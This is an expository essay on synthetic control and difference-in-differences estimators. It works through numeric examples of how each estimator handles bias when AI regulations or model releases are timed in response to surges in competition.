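# Synthetic control estimates of the effects of AI rules and model releases when timing is not random

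## Estimating what would have happened without a rule or release

A synthetic control is a weighted average of places, firms or other groups unaffected by an event, built to resemble the one group that was affected. Economists use it to estimate the effects of laws, conflicts and other large one-off events when no single unaffected country or company is similar enough to serve as a comparison. Researchers studying AI face the same problem. If the number of AI products or freelance jobs changes after a country restricts a chatbot or a company releases a new model, they have to estimate how much of that change would have happened anyway.

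It is hard to estimate what would have happened without an AI rule or model release because the timing is seldom random. A legislature may act because AI use is rising fast, and a company may rush out a model because a rival has just shown a better one. The rising use or the rivalry can change the outcome even without the rule or release, and an estimate that doesn't account for this will wrongly include that change in the effect.

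The method began with *The Economic Costs of Conflict* (Abadie and Gardeazabal, 2003), which estimated what the violence of ETA, the armed Basque separatist group, had cost the Basque economy. The rest of Spain was a poor comparison because the Basque Country in the 1960s was richer, more industrial and more densely populated than Spain as a whole. The paper therefore compared it with a weighted average of other Spanish regions. The weights that best matched the Basque Country before the violence were about 85 per cent Catalonia and 15 per cent Madrid. GDP per head in the Basque Country was similar to this average until 1975, when ETA's campaign became large, and then fell behind it by roughly 10 per cent over the 1980s and 1990s.

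Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, supplied a statistical model to justify the method and a placebo test, which repeats the estimate on units without the treatment. They applied the method to Proposition 99, a tobacco programme that California's voters passed in 1988. They estimate that by 2000 Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs of cigarettes per person per year than they would have without it.

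### Potential outcomes and parallel trends

Synthetic control uses panel data, which follow several units over several periods. A unit can be a country, an online forum, an occupation or a firm. The treatment is the rule, ban or release whose effect the researcher wants to estimate.

Statisticians describe each unit as having two potential outcomes in every period, one with the treatment and one without. After the treatment date, we can observe only the first for the treated unit. The second is the counterfactual, and the effect is the observed outcome minus the counterfactual. As Abadie (2021) points out in *Using Synthetic Controls*, all the difficulty lies in estimating the counterfactual. This definition allows the effect to differ from one period to the next, which matters for rules whose effects take a year or two to appear.

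This target concerns only the treated unit, in the periods when it was treated. Bottmer, Imbens and colleagues (2021), in *A Design-Based Perspective on Synthetic Control Methods*, count this narrowness as an advantage because nobody has to imagine the treatment where it makes no sense. Their example is German reunification, which is hard to picture happening to any country but West Germany. The drawback is that an estimate of the effect of one country's chatbot ban is not a forecast of the effect of a ban in another country.

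The older way to estimate what would have happened is difference-in-differences. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it arguably the most popular design for studying effects without an experiment. It subtracts the change in an untreated group's outcome from the change in the treated group's outcome over the same period. If weekly posts on one forum fall by 30 after a model release, and posts on forums the release did not affect fall by 10, the estimated effect is a fall of 20.

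That subtraction is right if, without the treatment, the average outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups. This assumption, called parallel trends, allows the groups to start at different levels.

Researchers usually defend the parallel trends assumption by showing that the two groups moved together before treatment. California fails this check because its cigarette sales peaked in the late 1970s and began to fall while sales elsewhere in the country were still climbing. By 1988, consumption was about 27 per cent higher in the rest of the United States. Passing the check also proves less than people tend to think, because parallel trends may well hold before treatment and fail after it, as *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) points out.

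A researcher may be unwilling to rule out any account of how units come to be treated, including one in which the units foresee their own future outcomes. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) shows that parallel trends is then guaranteed only if every unit's untreated outcome would have changed by exactly the same amount, which is true of few outcomes connected with AI.

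### How the weights come about

A synthetic control replaces the untreated group's plain average with a weighted one. The untreated units available for comparison form the donor pool, and each gets a weight. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. Within those limits, the researcher picks the weights that bring the weighted average closest to the treated unit before treatment, usually by minimising the sum of the squared gaps between them.

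Take average monthly launches of AI products in three countries, one of which passes a licensing rule just before the third period.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 (after the rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Donor B | 20 | 22 | 25 |
| Country with the rule | 14 | 16 | 16.8 |
| Synthetic control | 14 | 16 | 17.8 |

If donor A's weight is *w*, donor B's is 1 − *w*. The gap in the first period is 14 − 10*w* − 20(1 − *w*) = 10*w* − 6. The gap in the second period is 16 − 12*w* − 22(1 − *w*), which is also 10*w* − 6. Both gaps are zero when *w* = 0.6, so the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Applying them to the third period gives an estimated counterfactual of 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 25 = 17.8 launches. The country had 16.8, so the estimated effect of the rule is 16.8 − 17.8 = −1.0 launches a month.

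Difference-in-differences gives a different estimate from the same numbers, an effect of −1.2, because the plain average of the donors rises from 17 to 19 between the second and third periods while the treated country rises by 0.8. The two methods disagree because A gains 1 in the third period and B gains 3, and the plain average gives B more weight than synthetic control does. All three countries gained exactly 2 between the first and second periods, so a check for parallel trends would have found no problem.

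Real applications match on more than past outcomes. For California, Abadie and colleagues used cigarette prices, income, the share of people aged 15 to 24, beer consumption, and cigarette sales in three earlier years. They chose a second set of weights, for these predictors, so that the resulting blend of states best tracked California's cigarette sales before the programme. Only five of the 38 donor states received any weight: Utah (0.334), Nevada (0.234), Montana (0.199), Colorado (0.164) and Connecticut (0.069).

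The list of donors is usually short, so a sceptic can look at each one and say what is wrong with it. The weights also use only data from before the treatment. Abadie notes that a researcher can therefore publish them before the outcomes are known, or even before the policy starts, which leaves less room for picking the comparison that gives the desired answer. This would be easy to do for an AI law with a known start date.

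The limits on the weights prevent extrapolation. A weighted average of donors can never lie above the highest donor or below the lowest, so the method fails for a unit outside that range. New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales per person of any state in the sample in every year before Proposition 99, and no weighted average of the other states matches it closely. The average squared gap between New Hampshire and its synthetic control before 1988 is 3,437, compared with about 3 for California. A country with far more AI developers than any other would have the same problem, and Abadie advises against using a conventional synthetic control in such a case.

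### What drives the outcome

Whether a good match before treatment says anything about the period after it depends on what makes outcomes move. The usual description is a factor model:

*untreated outcome = loading × factor + fixed effects + idiosyncratic shock*

A factor is an unobserved condition, common to all units, that changes over time. For product launches, it might be competitive pressure among AI developers. A unit's loading is how strongly its outcome responds to the factor. A country with a dozen competing developers has a large loading, while a country whose companies mostly license foreign models has a small one. There can be several factors, each with its own loadings.

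A unit fixed effect never changes over time, such as the number of launches a country's large software industry produces in any month, whether or not it is racing. A period fixed effect moves all units by the same amount, as a worldwide fall in the price of computing might. The idiosyncratic shock is whatever remains, such as the effect of a bankruptcy or of a launch delayed by a month.

Difference-in-differences is a special case of this model. If competitive pressure never changed, it would add a constant to each country's outcome, and subtracting the earlier outcome would remove it. If all countries had the same loading, subtracting the donors' change would remove the effect of changes in pressure. When pressure changes and loadings differ, these subtractions don't fully remove its effect.

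A synthetic control should be a blend of donors whose average loading equals that of the treated unit, so that the factor moves both by the same amount and drops out of the gap between them. Loadings can't be observed, but a close match before the treatment is indirect evidence that they are equal. If the blend has the wrong loading, it should separate from the treated unit whenever competitive pressure rises or falls before the treatment. The two can stay together only if idiosyncratic shocks happen to cancel the difference in every period, which is unlikely when the record is long and the shocks are small. Abadie and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that a good match over a long record keeps the bias small.

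### Who gets the treatment, and when

*Identification and Inference for Synthetic Controls with Confounding* (Imbens and Viviano, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of confounding. Unit confounding occurs when which unit gets the treatment depends on loadings that also affect its outcome. Time confounding occurs when the treatment date depends on factors that also affect the outcome. In the paper's example, which states adopt a minimum wage depends on their characteristics, and when they adopt it depends on the wider economy.

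A country with many competing AI developers may be more likely than others to regulate them, which is unit confounding. If its parliament acts in the month when competition peaks, there is also time confounding.

A surge in AI use may both increase complaints about AI products and prompt lawmakers to pass a rule. The rule's timing is then related to the outcome being studied, the number of complaints. If the surge continues, complaints keep rising and a useful rule looks useless. If the surge was about to fade on its own, complaints fall and the rule appears to have reduced them. Lawmakers may also act on forecasts that past data may not reflect. *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026) gives the example of a government that foresees slower growth in only some regions and adopts a policy there to counter it.

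The same difficulty is greater when a developer releases a model in answer to a rival. Posts on a question-and-answer forum drop in the weeks after the release, but the rival's model came out in those weeks too, and the competition that led to both releases may have been drawing people away from the forum for months.

Ghanem and colleagues give a precise condition for judging how serious this problem is for difference-in-differences. Parallel trends can hold for every way decision-makers might use their information only if that information does not help predict, on average, how the outcome would have changed without the treatment. A company that releases early because a rival has launched is acting on information that does help predict this change. *Large-Sample Properties of the Synthetic Control Method under Selection on Unobservables* (Arkhangelsky and Hirshberg, 2023) states the requirement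 more bluntly: outside exceptional cases, the treatment may depend only on permanent characteristics of the units.

A synthetic control can do better if the blend has the right loading on the factor, because a surge in the factor then cancels out whenever it comes, and the timing doesn't bias the estimate. But when the date was chosen because of a surge, a wrong loading is harder to notice before that date and causes a larger error after it.

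The three countries in the table can illustrate this. Suppose an index of competitive pressure was 0 in the first two periods and jumped to 2 in the third, and that this jump was the reason for the licensing rule. Suppose also that donor A has a loading of 0 and donor B a loading of 1, and that, besides any effect of competitive pressure, every country gained 2 launches between the first and second periods and 1 between the second and third. These values reproduce the donors' figures exactly. The synthetic control is 40 per cent donor B, so its loading is 0.4, and the estimate of −1.0 is correct if the country with the rule has the same loading. If that country's loading were 0.9, it would have reached 18.8 launches without the rule, and the true effect would be −2.0. If its loading were 0, it would have reached 17, and the effect would be −0.2.

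All three possibilities fit the first two periods perfectly, because pressure did not change during them and so could not reveal a difference in loadings. The proof in Abadie and colleagues rules this out by assuming that the factors vary enough before the treatment. Some later estimators, including synthetic difference-in-differences, weight the earlier periods as well as the donors.

Abadie and Gardeazabal recognised that timing was a problem in their study of the Basque Country. Spain's economy slumped from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, just when ETA was most active, so they could not have separated the effects of the two using Basque data alone. They also argued that the economy had not determined the timing of the violence, because the conflict had no direct economic motive and the region was among the richest in Spain when it began. That argument is reasonable for a separatist campaign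 but much harder to make for a model launch, which is a commercial decision.

Imbens and Viviano assume that who gets the treatment is independent of when, which lets them study the two kinds of confounding separately. This assumption is another problem in studying AI, because a company that rushes out a model under pressure from a rival determines both with one decision, and the companies that respond most strongly to pressure are probably the ones that rush.

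### The other conditions

Even if the treatment date were random, the method would still require, among other things, that nobody responds to the treatment before its official date. Such early responses are called anticipation. *Evaluating the effects of policy interventions subject to early adoption* (2026) studies a clear example, American programmes for monitoring prescriptions of drugs such as opioids. Before use of these programmes became compulsory, there was a period when the resources were already in place and could be adopted early. Many AI laws have a similar gap between passage and enforcement, during which firms can start to comply or leave. The usual remedy is to move the treatment date in the data back to before any response could have begun. Abadie explains that this is fairly safe because the method estimates a separate effect for each period, so the estimates for the early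 periods now counted as treated will be near zero if nothing happened in them.

The treatment must also not affect the donors, the untreated units used for comparison. Such an effect is called a spillover. In the California study, the worry was that anti-smoking sentiment would spread to other states, or that tobacco companies would move advertising money from those states to California. Either would have lowered smoking in the donor states and made the programme look less effective than it was. Dropping the donors most exposed to spillovers helps, but these are often neighbours that make good donors because they share the treated unit's economic conditions. When a model goes on sale worldwide on one day, it may be hard to find any donor that the release did not affect.

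The last two requirements are hard to meet together. The relation between the treated unit and its donors has to stay the same over time, which in the factor model means constant loadings, and the record before the treatment has to be long enough to show that relation. With few periods, many donors and a noisy outcome, some blend of donors will match the treated unit by chance, and the match will be weak evidence about the loadings. California had 19 years of data from before its treatment.

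Arkhangelsky and Hirshberg find that with many units and enough periods before treatment, synthetic control gives reliable estimates even when treatment responds to past fluctuations in the outcome, a setting in which difference-in-differences fails. In their simulations, however, synthetic control fails when shocks fade quickly in some units and slowly in others and this difference affects which units are treated, because matching on past outcomes captures differences in average level but not in persistence. A longer record also includes earlier periods when the loadings may have been different. For example, a forum's traffic in 2015 predates chatbots that could answer the forum's questions, so it may reveal little about how strongly that forum responds to competition among AI developers now.

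## How the main estimators work and what bias remains when timing is not random

The estimate in the licensing example was unreliable because the synthetic control might have the wrong loading and competitive pressure jumped just as the rule arrived. We can guard against this by matching the synthetic control's loading to the treated unit's, or by matching the months after the rule to earlier months when pressure was just as high. A wrong loading doesn't bias the second comparison, because the factor is the same in both periods. The main estimators differ in which match they rely on, and some try to estimate the factor itself.

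A new example shows how much the choice of estimator matters. Suppose a country passes an AI rule whose true effect is −0.5 product launches a month. Lawmakers acted during a surge in competitive pressure, so an index of that pressure averages 0 before the rule and 2 after it. The loading on this index is 1.5 for the country, 0.7 for the average donor, and 1.2 for the synthetic control built from the donors. Idiosyncratic shocks are zero, to keep the arithmetic short.

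### Synthetic control with an intercept

The original synthetic control has to match the treated unit's level as well as its movements, but adding an intercept removes the need to match the level. The researcher allows a constant gap between the treated unit and the weighted donors, and picks the weights that keep the gap as steady as possible before treatment. The estimated effect is the gap after treatment minus the average gap before it. Subtracting each unit's pre-treatment average before choosing the weights gives the same answer, so economists also call this the demeaned synthetic control.

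The subtraction removes unit fixed effects. Period fixed effects cancel because the weights sum to one. If the weights summed to 0.9, a rise of 10 launches in every unit would leave 1 launch in the gap, and the researcher would mistake it for an effect of the rule.

The loadings still have to match. In the example they differ by 0.3, so the surge alone widens the gap by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Adding this to the true effect of −0.5 gives an estimate of +0.1, so a rule that reduced launches appears to have slightly increased them.

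According to Imbens and Viviano, the loadings that influenced which unit got the treatment must match exactly. The others can differ as long as they are unrelated to that choice, but a confidence interval then has to allow for them. The treatment date may depend on the factors in any way. Exact matching is realistic only if the choice of unit depends on a few characteristics, because it would be hard to find a blend of donors that matched dozens of unrelated ones. In their minimum-wage example, a state's decision may depend on a few broad sectors of its economy but not on every sector separately. A parliament that regulates because its country has many AI developers and many chatbot users is also basing its decision on only a few characteristics.

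### Horizontal regression

The data can be arranged in a table with a row for each unit and a column for each period. A synthetic control estimates what the treated unit's outcome would have been without treatment from other rows in the same column, which is why economists also call it vertical regression. Horizontal regression predicts the treated unit's later outcomes from earlier ones in the same row.

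The weights are now on periods, and the researcher estimates them from the donors, whose untreated outcomes are known both before and after the treatment date. Each donor's later outcome is predicted by a weighted average of its earlier outcomes plus a constant that is the same for all donors. The researcher chooses the weights and constant that make these predictions most accurate, then applies them to the treated unit.

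Horizontal regression works if the weighted earlier periods had the same factor values as the periods after the treatment. Pressure then contributes nothing to the change between them, whatever a unit's loading. The method therefore remains valid under any form of unit confounding, even if the country with the rule is the most exposed to pressure. Under Imbens and Viviano's conditions, only the factors that influenced the date must match exactly, and again there can be only a few of them.

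This condition is hard to meet when a surge prompted the rule. A weighted average of earlier periods can't exceed the highest of them, so if pressure was at a record high when lawmakers acted, no weights will reproduce it. Suppose the best available weights give an average pressure of 1.5 over earlier periods. The constant captures the donors' average change between those periods and the period after the rule, of which pressure contributes 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Pressure contributes 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 to the treated country's change. The difference of 0.4 is added to the estimate, which comes out at −0.1.

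### Synthetic difference-in-differences

Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues introduced synthetic difference-in-differences in 2021. It uses weights on both the comparison units and the periods before treatment. The estimate is the treated unit's change from the weighted earlier periods to the period after treatment, minus the synthetic control's change between the same periods.

In the example, the treated country changes by −0.5 + 1.5 × 0.5 = +0.25. The synthetic control changes by 1.2 × 0.5 = +0.6. The estimate is 0.25 − 0.6 = −0.35, which is much closer to the true effect than +0.1.

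The general result follows in the same way. Without noise, and leaving out the fixed effects because they cancel, the two changes are:

*treated change = true effect + treated loading × (factor after − weighted factor before)*

*synthetic change = synthetic loading × (factor after − weighted factor before)*

Subtracting the second line from the first and moving the true effect to the left gives the bias:

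*estimate − true effect = (treated loading − synthetic loading) × (factor after − weighted factor before)*

The bias is the mismatch in loadings multiplied by the mismatch in factors, so it is zero if either mismatch is zero. Imbens and Viviano call this double robustness. Their printed formula has the true effect minus the estimate on the left-hand side, which reverses the sign, but the last line of their proof agrees with the version above. The sign indicates whether an estimate is likely to be too high or too low. If a country responds more strongly to competition than its synthetic control does, and passes its rule during a surge, the estimated effect on launches will be too high.

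The same formula covers the other estimators, because each is a double difference with some of the weights set equal. An intercept gives all earlier periods equal weight, the constant in a horizontal regression gives all donors equal weight, and ordinary difference-in-differences does both.

| Estimator | Mismatch in loadings | Mismatch in pressure | Bias | Estimate (truth: −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
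| Difference-in-differences | 0.8 | 2 | +1.6 | +1.1 |
| Synthetic control with an intercept | 0.3 | 2 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Horizontal regression | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.15 | −0.35 |

With several factors, the total bias is the sum of one product for each factor. For example, if the donor weights match the loadings on competitive pressure and the period weights match the level of interest rates, both products are zero, and so is the total bias.

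One reason not to rely too heavily on double robustness is that Imbens and Viviano can multiply the two average mismatches only because they assume that who gets the treatment is independent of when. That assumption is doubtful for model releases. Suppose that half the time, a company with a loading 0.3 above its synthetic control releases a model when pressure is 0.5 above the weighted earlier periods, and the other half, a company with a loading 0.3 below releases one when pressure is 0.5 below. Both mismatches average zero, but their product is always +0.15.

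The formula takes the weights as given, but in practice the researcher has to estimate them from noisy data. Imbens and Viviano estimate them by minimising the squared gaps plus a penalty on large weights. They find that the error in the period weights need not shrink to zero if the donors' loadings are confounded in arbitrary ways, and the same is true of the donor weights when the factors are confounded. So a synthetic control is guaranteed to tolerate any relation between the date and the factors only if the weights are known. Their theory also requires weights spread over many donors, which excludes a comparison as concentrated as the one for California, which uses five states.

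They also assume that the treatment has the same effect on every unit in every period, as *Causal Inference Using Factor Models* (2026) points out. If effects vary, the researcher gets a weighted average of them, and the need to match may determine the weights. This matters most when the researcher pools several countries whose rules differ in strictness.

### Estimating the factors themselves

A researcher who knew the factors and the treated unit's loadings could multiply them to get the counterfactual. Researchers use three well-known methods to try to do this.

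Jushan Bai's 2009 method of interactive fixed effects estimates factors and loadings by least squares. The researcher chooses the number of factors and guesses their initial values, then regresses each unit's outcomes on the factors to estimate the loadings. Next, the researcher regresses each period's outcomes on those loadings to improve the factor estimates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. The treatment effect is another coefficient in the same model.

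Yiqing Xu's generalized synthetic control, from 2017, estimates the factors from the donors alone, so the treatment can't contaminate them. It then regresses the treated unit's pre-treatment outcomes on these factors to get the unit's loadings, and multiplies the loadings by the later factor values to get the counterfactual. In the example, the method would use the donors to estimate that pressure rose to 2, and the treated country's response to earlier changes in pressure to estimate its loading of 1.5. The counterfactual would rise by 3 and the estimated effect would be exactly −0.5.

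Matrix completion, which Athey and colleagues adapted to this problem in 2021, uses the table of units and periods. It leaves the treated unit's cells blank after the treatment, then fills them from a table that fits the observed cells and that a few factors can mostly reproduce. The method penalizes complexity instead of fixing the number of factors.

None of these methods needs a blend of donors that resembles the treated unit, but they are more demanding in other ways. The factors that matter still have to move before the treatment, so Xu's method couldn't recover the treated country's loading in the licensing example either. There also have to be few factors overall. Imbens and Viviano stress that a synthetic control has to match only the few loadings that influenced the treatment, while least squares has to recover every factor that moves the outcome. Those factors could include many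 small industry shocks unrelated to the rule. Some of the guarantees for least squares also assume that the researcher knows the number of factors.

Finally, both the number of units and the number of periods must be large. Ferman and Pinto (2021) note in *Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Pre-Treatment Fit* that, with a fixed number of donors, reliable estimates of the loadings require strong assumptions about the idiosyncratic shocks. According to *Causal Inference Using Factor Models*, a factor estimator and a synthetic control generally give different estimates for one unit in one period, even in very large samples. An author who reports the effect of a model release in a single month should probably show both estimates.

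### Why a longer record may not help

The noise-free examples differ from almost any real dataset, where noise affects the donor weights. The proof in Abadie and colleagues assumes a perfect match before the treatment. Ferman and Pinto study imperfect matches with a fixed number of donors and find that if the treatment is related to unobserved factors, the bias generally remains however long the record is.

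The reason lies in how the researcher chooses the weights. Over a very long record with one factor, and with an intercept, the average squared gap before the treatment approaches:

*(mismatch in loadings)² × variance of the factor + variance of the shocks × (1 + sum of squared weights)*

The researcher wants zero mismatch in loadings, but the procedure minimises the whole expression. The last part of the expression is smallest when the weights are equal, because averaging over donors cancels some of their noise. The chosen weights are therefore a compromise between matching the loading and averaging out noise.

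In the licensing example, donors A and B have loadings of 0 and 1. If the treated country has a loading of 0.9, the correct weight on B is 0.9. If pressure has a variance of 1 and each country's shocks have a variance of 0.5, the average squared gap with the correct weight is 0.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.01) = 0.91. With a weight of 0.7, it is 0.2² + 0.5 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.09) = 0.83, the lowest possible value. The procedure therefore gives B a weight of 0.7 even with unlimited data. If pressure then rises from an average of 0 to 2, the bias is 0.2 × 2 = +0.4.

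Ferman and Pinto illustrate this with simulations based on monthly employment in the 50 US states and the District of Columbia. They fit a four-factor model to the real data, use it to generate artificial data, and raise the first factor by two standard deviations after an imaginary treatment that has no effect. When the treated state has the second-largest loading on that factor, the demeaned synthetic control has a bias of 1.04 with 10 years of earlier data, 0.68 with 40 years and 0.60 with 100 years. Difference-in-differences has a bias of about 2.1 in all three cases. The synthetic control removes much of the bias, but would never remove all of it, however many years of earlier data were available. When the treated state's loading is near the middle of the range, the bias is close to zero, because fairly equal weights on the other states happen to match that loading.

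This doesn't contradict the result of Abadie and colleagues. A near-perfect match over a long record is likely only if the idiosyncratic shocks are small, and in that case the compromise barely changes the weights. Chance can make a match look better than it is, and so can a strong trend common to all units, which can make two lines look almost identical on a chart. Ferman and Pinto recommend subtracting the donors' average from every series and checking the match again. AI adoption has risen steeply almost everywhere, so a chart of raw usage is likely to overstate how good the match is.

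Ferman and Pinto apply this check to the Basque study. The synthetic Basque Country tracks the real one very closely in the original figures, and less closely but still reasonably well once the common trend is removed. The demeaned synthetic control also gives a larger effect of the violence than difference-in-differences does (p = 0.023 for the difference), which they take as a sign that both estimates may be biased. They still keep the original conclusion, because the better estimator gives the larger effect and the gap after 1975 is much bigger than the errors before it. This argument wouldn't support an AI study in which the better estimator gives a smaller effect.

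The test assumes that the factors and shocks are statistically stable over time. Also, if the match is truly good or there are many donors, a difference between the two estimators doesn't show that the synthetic control is wrong, since the error may be only in the difference-in-differences estimate.

### What the intercept repairs

Ferman and Pinto also show that a synthetic control without an intercept can be biased in a setting where difference-in-differences is not. This can happen when lawmakers respond only to permanent features of their country and the country has unusually few launches. Matching that low level would require putting nearly all the weight on one or two donors, which would add their noise to the estimate. The procedure instead spreads the weights more widely and leaves a permanent gap in levels. In the simulations, the estimate for a state with the second-lowest fixed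 effect has a bias of about −0.6, however long the record is. Demeaning the data removes almost all of this bias.

By the product formula, with equal weights on the earlier periods, the bias is zero if the factor has the same average after the treatment as before. Difference-in-differences needs the same condition. When it holds and the variances are also stable, the demeaned synthetic control is at least as accurate as difference-in-differences. A rule passed during a surge breaks the condition, and demeaning alone can't remove the resulting bias. The demeaned estimator is then usually, but not always, less biased than difference-in-differences. If a factor with little variance prompted the treatment, and the donors' simple average happens to match the treated unit's loading on that factor, difference-in-differences can be closer to the truth.

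The intercept also has drawbacks. It allows extrapolation, because a country's synthetic control can now consist entirely of donors whose levels are far from its own. It also gives up matching on levels, which can help to match loadings if, for example, countries with many launches respond more strongly to competition.

### When many donors solve the problem

Ferman (2019), in *On the Properties of the Synthetic Control Estimator*, proves that the bias vanishes as the numbers of pre-treatment periods and donors both grow, even when treatment is related to the factors and the match is imperfect. The main condition is that weights spread over more and more donors can reproduce the treated unit's loadings, so the researcher can match and average without compromising between them.

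Suppose there are 50 countries like donor A and 50 like donor B. The weights within each group are equal, so the noise term counts one-fiftieth as much as before. Minimising the average squared gap puts a weight of 0.892 on the B group, close to the correct weight of 0.9. When pressure rises to 2, the bias is less than 0.02, compared with 0.4 when there was one donor of each kind.

The match before the treatment doesn't become perfect in this case, because the treated country's own shocks remain in the gap between it and its synthetic control. Ferman shows that the average squared gap converges to the variance of these shocks. An imperfect match is therefore not always a reason to abandon the method, although the original papers advise against using it when the fit is poor.

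The usual limits on the weights leave little room to fit noise, so the result can hold even with more donors than periods. Ferman compares this with an ordinary regression that places no limits on the weights. In a simple case with one factor, the variance of the regression-based estimate is 1/(1 − *c*) times as large, where *c* is the number of donors divided by the number of earlier periods. With 30 donors and 40 earlier periods, the variance is four times as large.

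Adding donors reduces the bias only if they help reproduce the treated country's loading. If only two other countries respond to competition as the treated country does, the weight has to stay on those two, and the bias that Ferman and Pinto found remains.

A typical study of a national AI rule is in this position. It has one treated country, perhaps a dozen others with comparable AI industries, and a short record, because chatbots came into wide use only in late 2022. Studies of occupations, freelancers or online forums can have hundreds of donors, which is closer to Ferman's case. But if a new model affects all writing jobs, the remaining donors may be manual occupations that hardly respond to competition among AI developers, and adding more of them would not help.

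Ferman and Pinto suggest reporting the square root of the sum of the squared weights as a simple diagnostic. A hundred equally weighted donors would give 0.1. California's five weights give 0.49, about the same as four equally weighted states. In the simulations, the bias was largest where the weights were most concentrated.

Both papers assume that the treatment is unrelated to shocks specific to the treated unit. If a government restricts a chatbot because of a data leak that affected only its own citizens, the leak itself may change usage. Adding more donors doesn't remove the resulting bias, because the leak affected none of them.

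### Instruments and proxies

When donors are few, another remedy is to use extra data to separate the factor from the noise. A donor's outcome is an imperfect measurement, or proxy, of the factor because it also contains the donor's own shocks. *Theory for Identification and Inference with Synthetic Controls* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses proximal causal inference, which works with such proxies and doesn't require the regression of the treated unit on the donors to fit well.

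The simplest version uses an instrument, here a variable that moves with the factor but is unrelated to the shocks of the treated unit and the donors. The outcome of another country, C, can serve as the instrument if the researcher keeps C out of the donor pool. The researcher then chooses weights that make the gap between the treated country and its synthetic control uncorrelated with C's outcome before the treatment, rather than weights that make the gap as small as possible.

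To see why this works, consider what the gap contains. It is the mismatch in loadings times pressure, plus the shocks of the treated country and the donors. If those shocks are unrelated to C's outcome, the covariance is:

*mismatch in loadings × C's loading × variance of the factor*

This is zero only if the mismatch is zero. In the two-donor example, the weight on B would be 0.9 instead of 0.7 in a long record, because the noise would no longer affect the choice.

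The method fails if C doesn't respond to the factor, since the covariance is then zero for any weights. With several factors, the researcher needs at least as many instruments as factors, and the instruments must respond to the factors in different ways. Shocks must also be uncorrelated across countries. A regional power cut that hits both C and a donor would violate this condition. If the instrument is an earlier value of the outcome, shocks must not persist from one period to the next, an assumption that is doubtful for most measures of AI use.

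In *Orthogonalized Synthetic Controls*, Fry (2026) points out that an instrument has to be untreated only before the treatment date. In an AI study, a neighbouring country that feels the spillovers of a ban, or passes its own ban a month later, is a bad donor but can still be a good instrument. Fry recommends using only such units as instruments, because searching the data for the best split between donors and instruments can distort the final inference.

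Even with instruments, many different sets of weights may satisfy the conditions, which makes the uncertainty of the estimate hard to work out. Fry's estimator deals with this in steps. Among all weights for which the average product of each instrument and the gap is close to zero before the treatment, the researcher picks those with the smallest sum of squares. The next step is a correction to the average gap after the treatment:

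*estimate = average gap after + sum over instruments of (coefficient × average of instrument × gap before)*

The coefficients are chosen so that a small error in the weights changes the two parts by nearly equal and opposite amounts, which is called orthogonalization. The estimate then has an approximately normal distribution, even though the weights don't. When Fry applies the method to Sweden's carbon pricing, the estimated effect on emissions is statistically significant, while the estimates from several other methods are not.

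The theory requires many periods before and after the treatment. This is feasible for a rule that has been in force for years, but poorly suited to a model release, because a researcher may have only a few months of data between one release and the next.

### Reporting a range

Each method so far produces a single counterfactual. Liu (2025), in *Synthetic Parallel Trends*, notes that many sets of weights may reproduce the treated unit's movements before the treatment, and that data from that period can't show which set is right. Liu therefore keeps all of them and reports the range of effects they imply.

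In the licensing example, all three countries gained 2 launches between the first and second periods, so any weights on donors A and B reproduce the trend of the country with the rule. In the third period A gained 1 and B gained 3, so without the rule that country would have gained between 1 and 3, reaching between 17 and 19 launches. It had 16.8, so the effect is between −2.2 and −0.2. The synthetic control's estimate of −1.0 and the difference-in-differences estimate of −1.2 are both in this range, and the data provide no reason to prefer either.

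The range would be narrower if the earlier data identified the loadings more precisely. Suppose there were one more early period, in which pressure was 1 before falling to 0. As pressure eased, donor B's launches would have fallen relative to donor A's, and the treated country's would have fallen by some fraction of that amount. Only one set of weights would reproduce that fraction, so the range would shrink to a single number.

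The range again depends much on the limits placed on the weights. Liu shows that if weights can be negative and there are no other restrictions, the range is either a single number or the whole number line. Ruling out negative weights keeps the counterfactual change between the smallest and largest changes among the donors.

The method's main weakness when timing isn't random is its assumption that, without treatment, the treated unit's change would be a weighted average of the donors' changes in every period, including after the treatment date. If the country with the licensing rule had a loading of 1.5, it would have gained 4 launches without the rule and the true effect would be −3.2, well outside the range. A country that regulates because competition affects it more than anywhere else could easily have such a loading. Liu takes the treatment date as given and doesn't model why it was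 chosen.

A confidence set for the range also requires data from inside each unit, such as survey answers from individual workers or records from individual firms, because Liu measures sampling error from the variation among them. A study with only a monthly total for each country could calculate the range but not Liu's confidence set.

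## The view that only leftover shocks are random

To put a margin of error on an estimate, a researcher has to decide what could have turned out differently. One view is that only the leftover, or idiosyncratic, shocks could have. A researcher who takes this view conditions on the factors and loadings, which means holding them at their actual values, and asks how far the shocks might have pushed the estimate from the truth.

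### The case for holding the factors fixed

Suppose a parliament wants to know how many product launches its licensing rule prevented during a surge in competitive pressure. The surge and the country's exposure to it are already given, so the calculation should hold both fixed. A calculation that also included hypothetical calmer years, in which parliament might never have passed the rule, would not measure the rule's effect during that surge.

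A good match makes the argument stronger, because the surge then cancels out and only shocks can make the estimate wrong. Treating pressure as random would then widen the interval to allow for something that causes no error.

Researchers who take this view also don't have to explain why the rule came when it did. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2017), in *An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls*, count this as an advantage because modeling how treatments come about is notoriously hard when only a few units receive them.

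All of this depends on the treated unit and its synthetic control having the same factor loadings. If the loadings differ, holding the factor fixed makes the resulting bias a fixed number but doesn't remove it, and an interval based only on the shocks doesn't account for it.

### The synthetic difference-in-differences standard error

Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2018), in *Synthetic Difference in Differences*, divide the error of their estimator into a bias from the factors and noise from the shocks. If shocks are unrelated over time and equally variable everywhere, and the weights are known, the noise has this variance:

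*shock variance × (1/treated units + sum of squared donor weights) × (1/treated periods + sum of squared period weights)*

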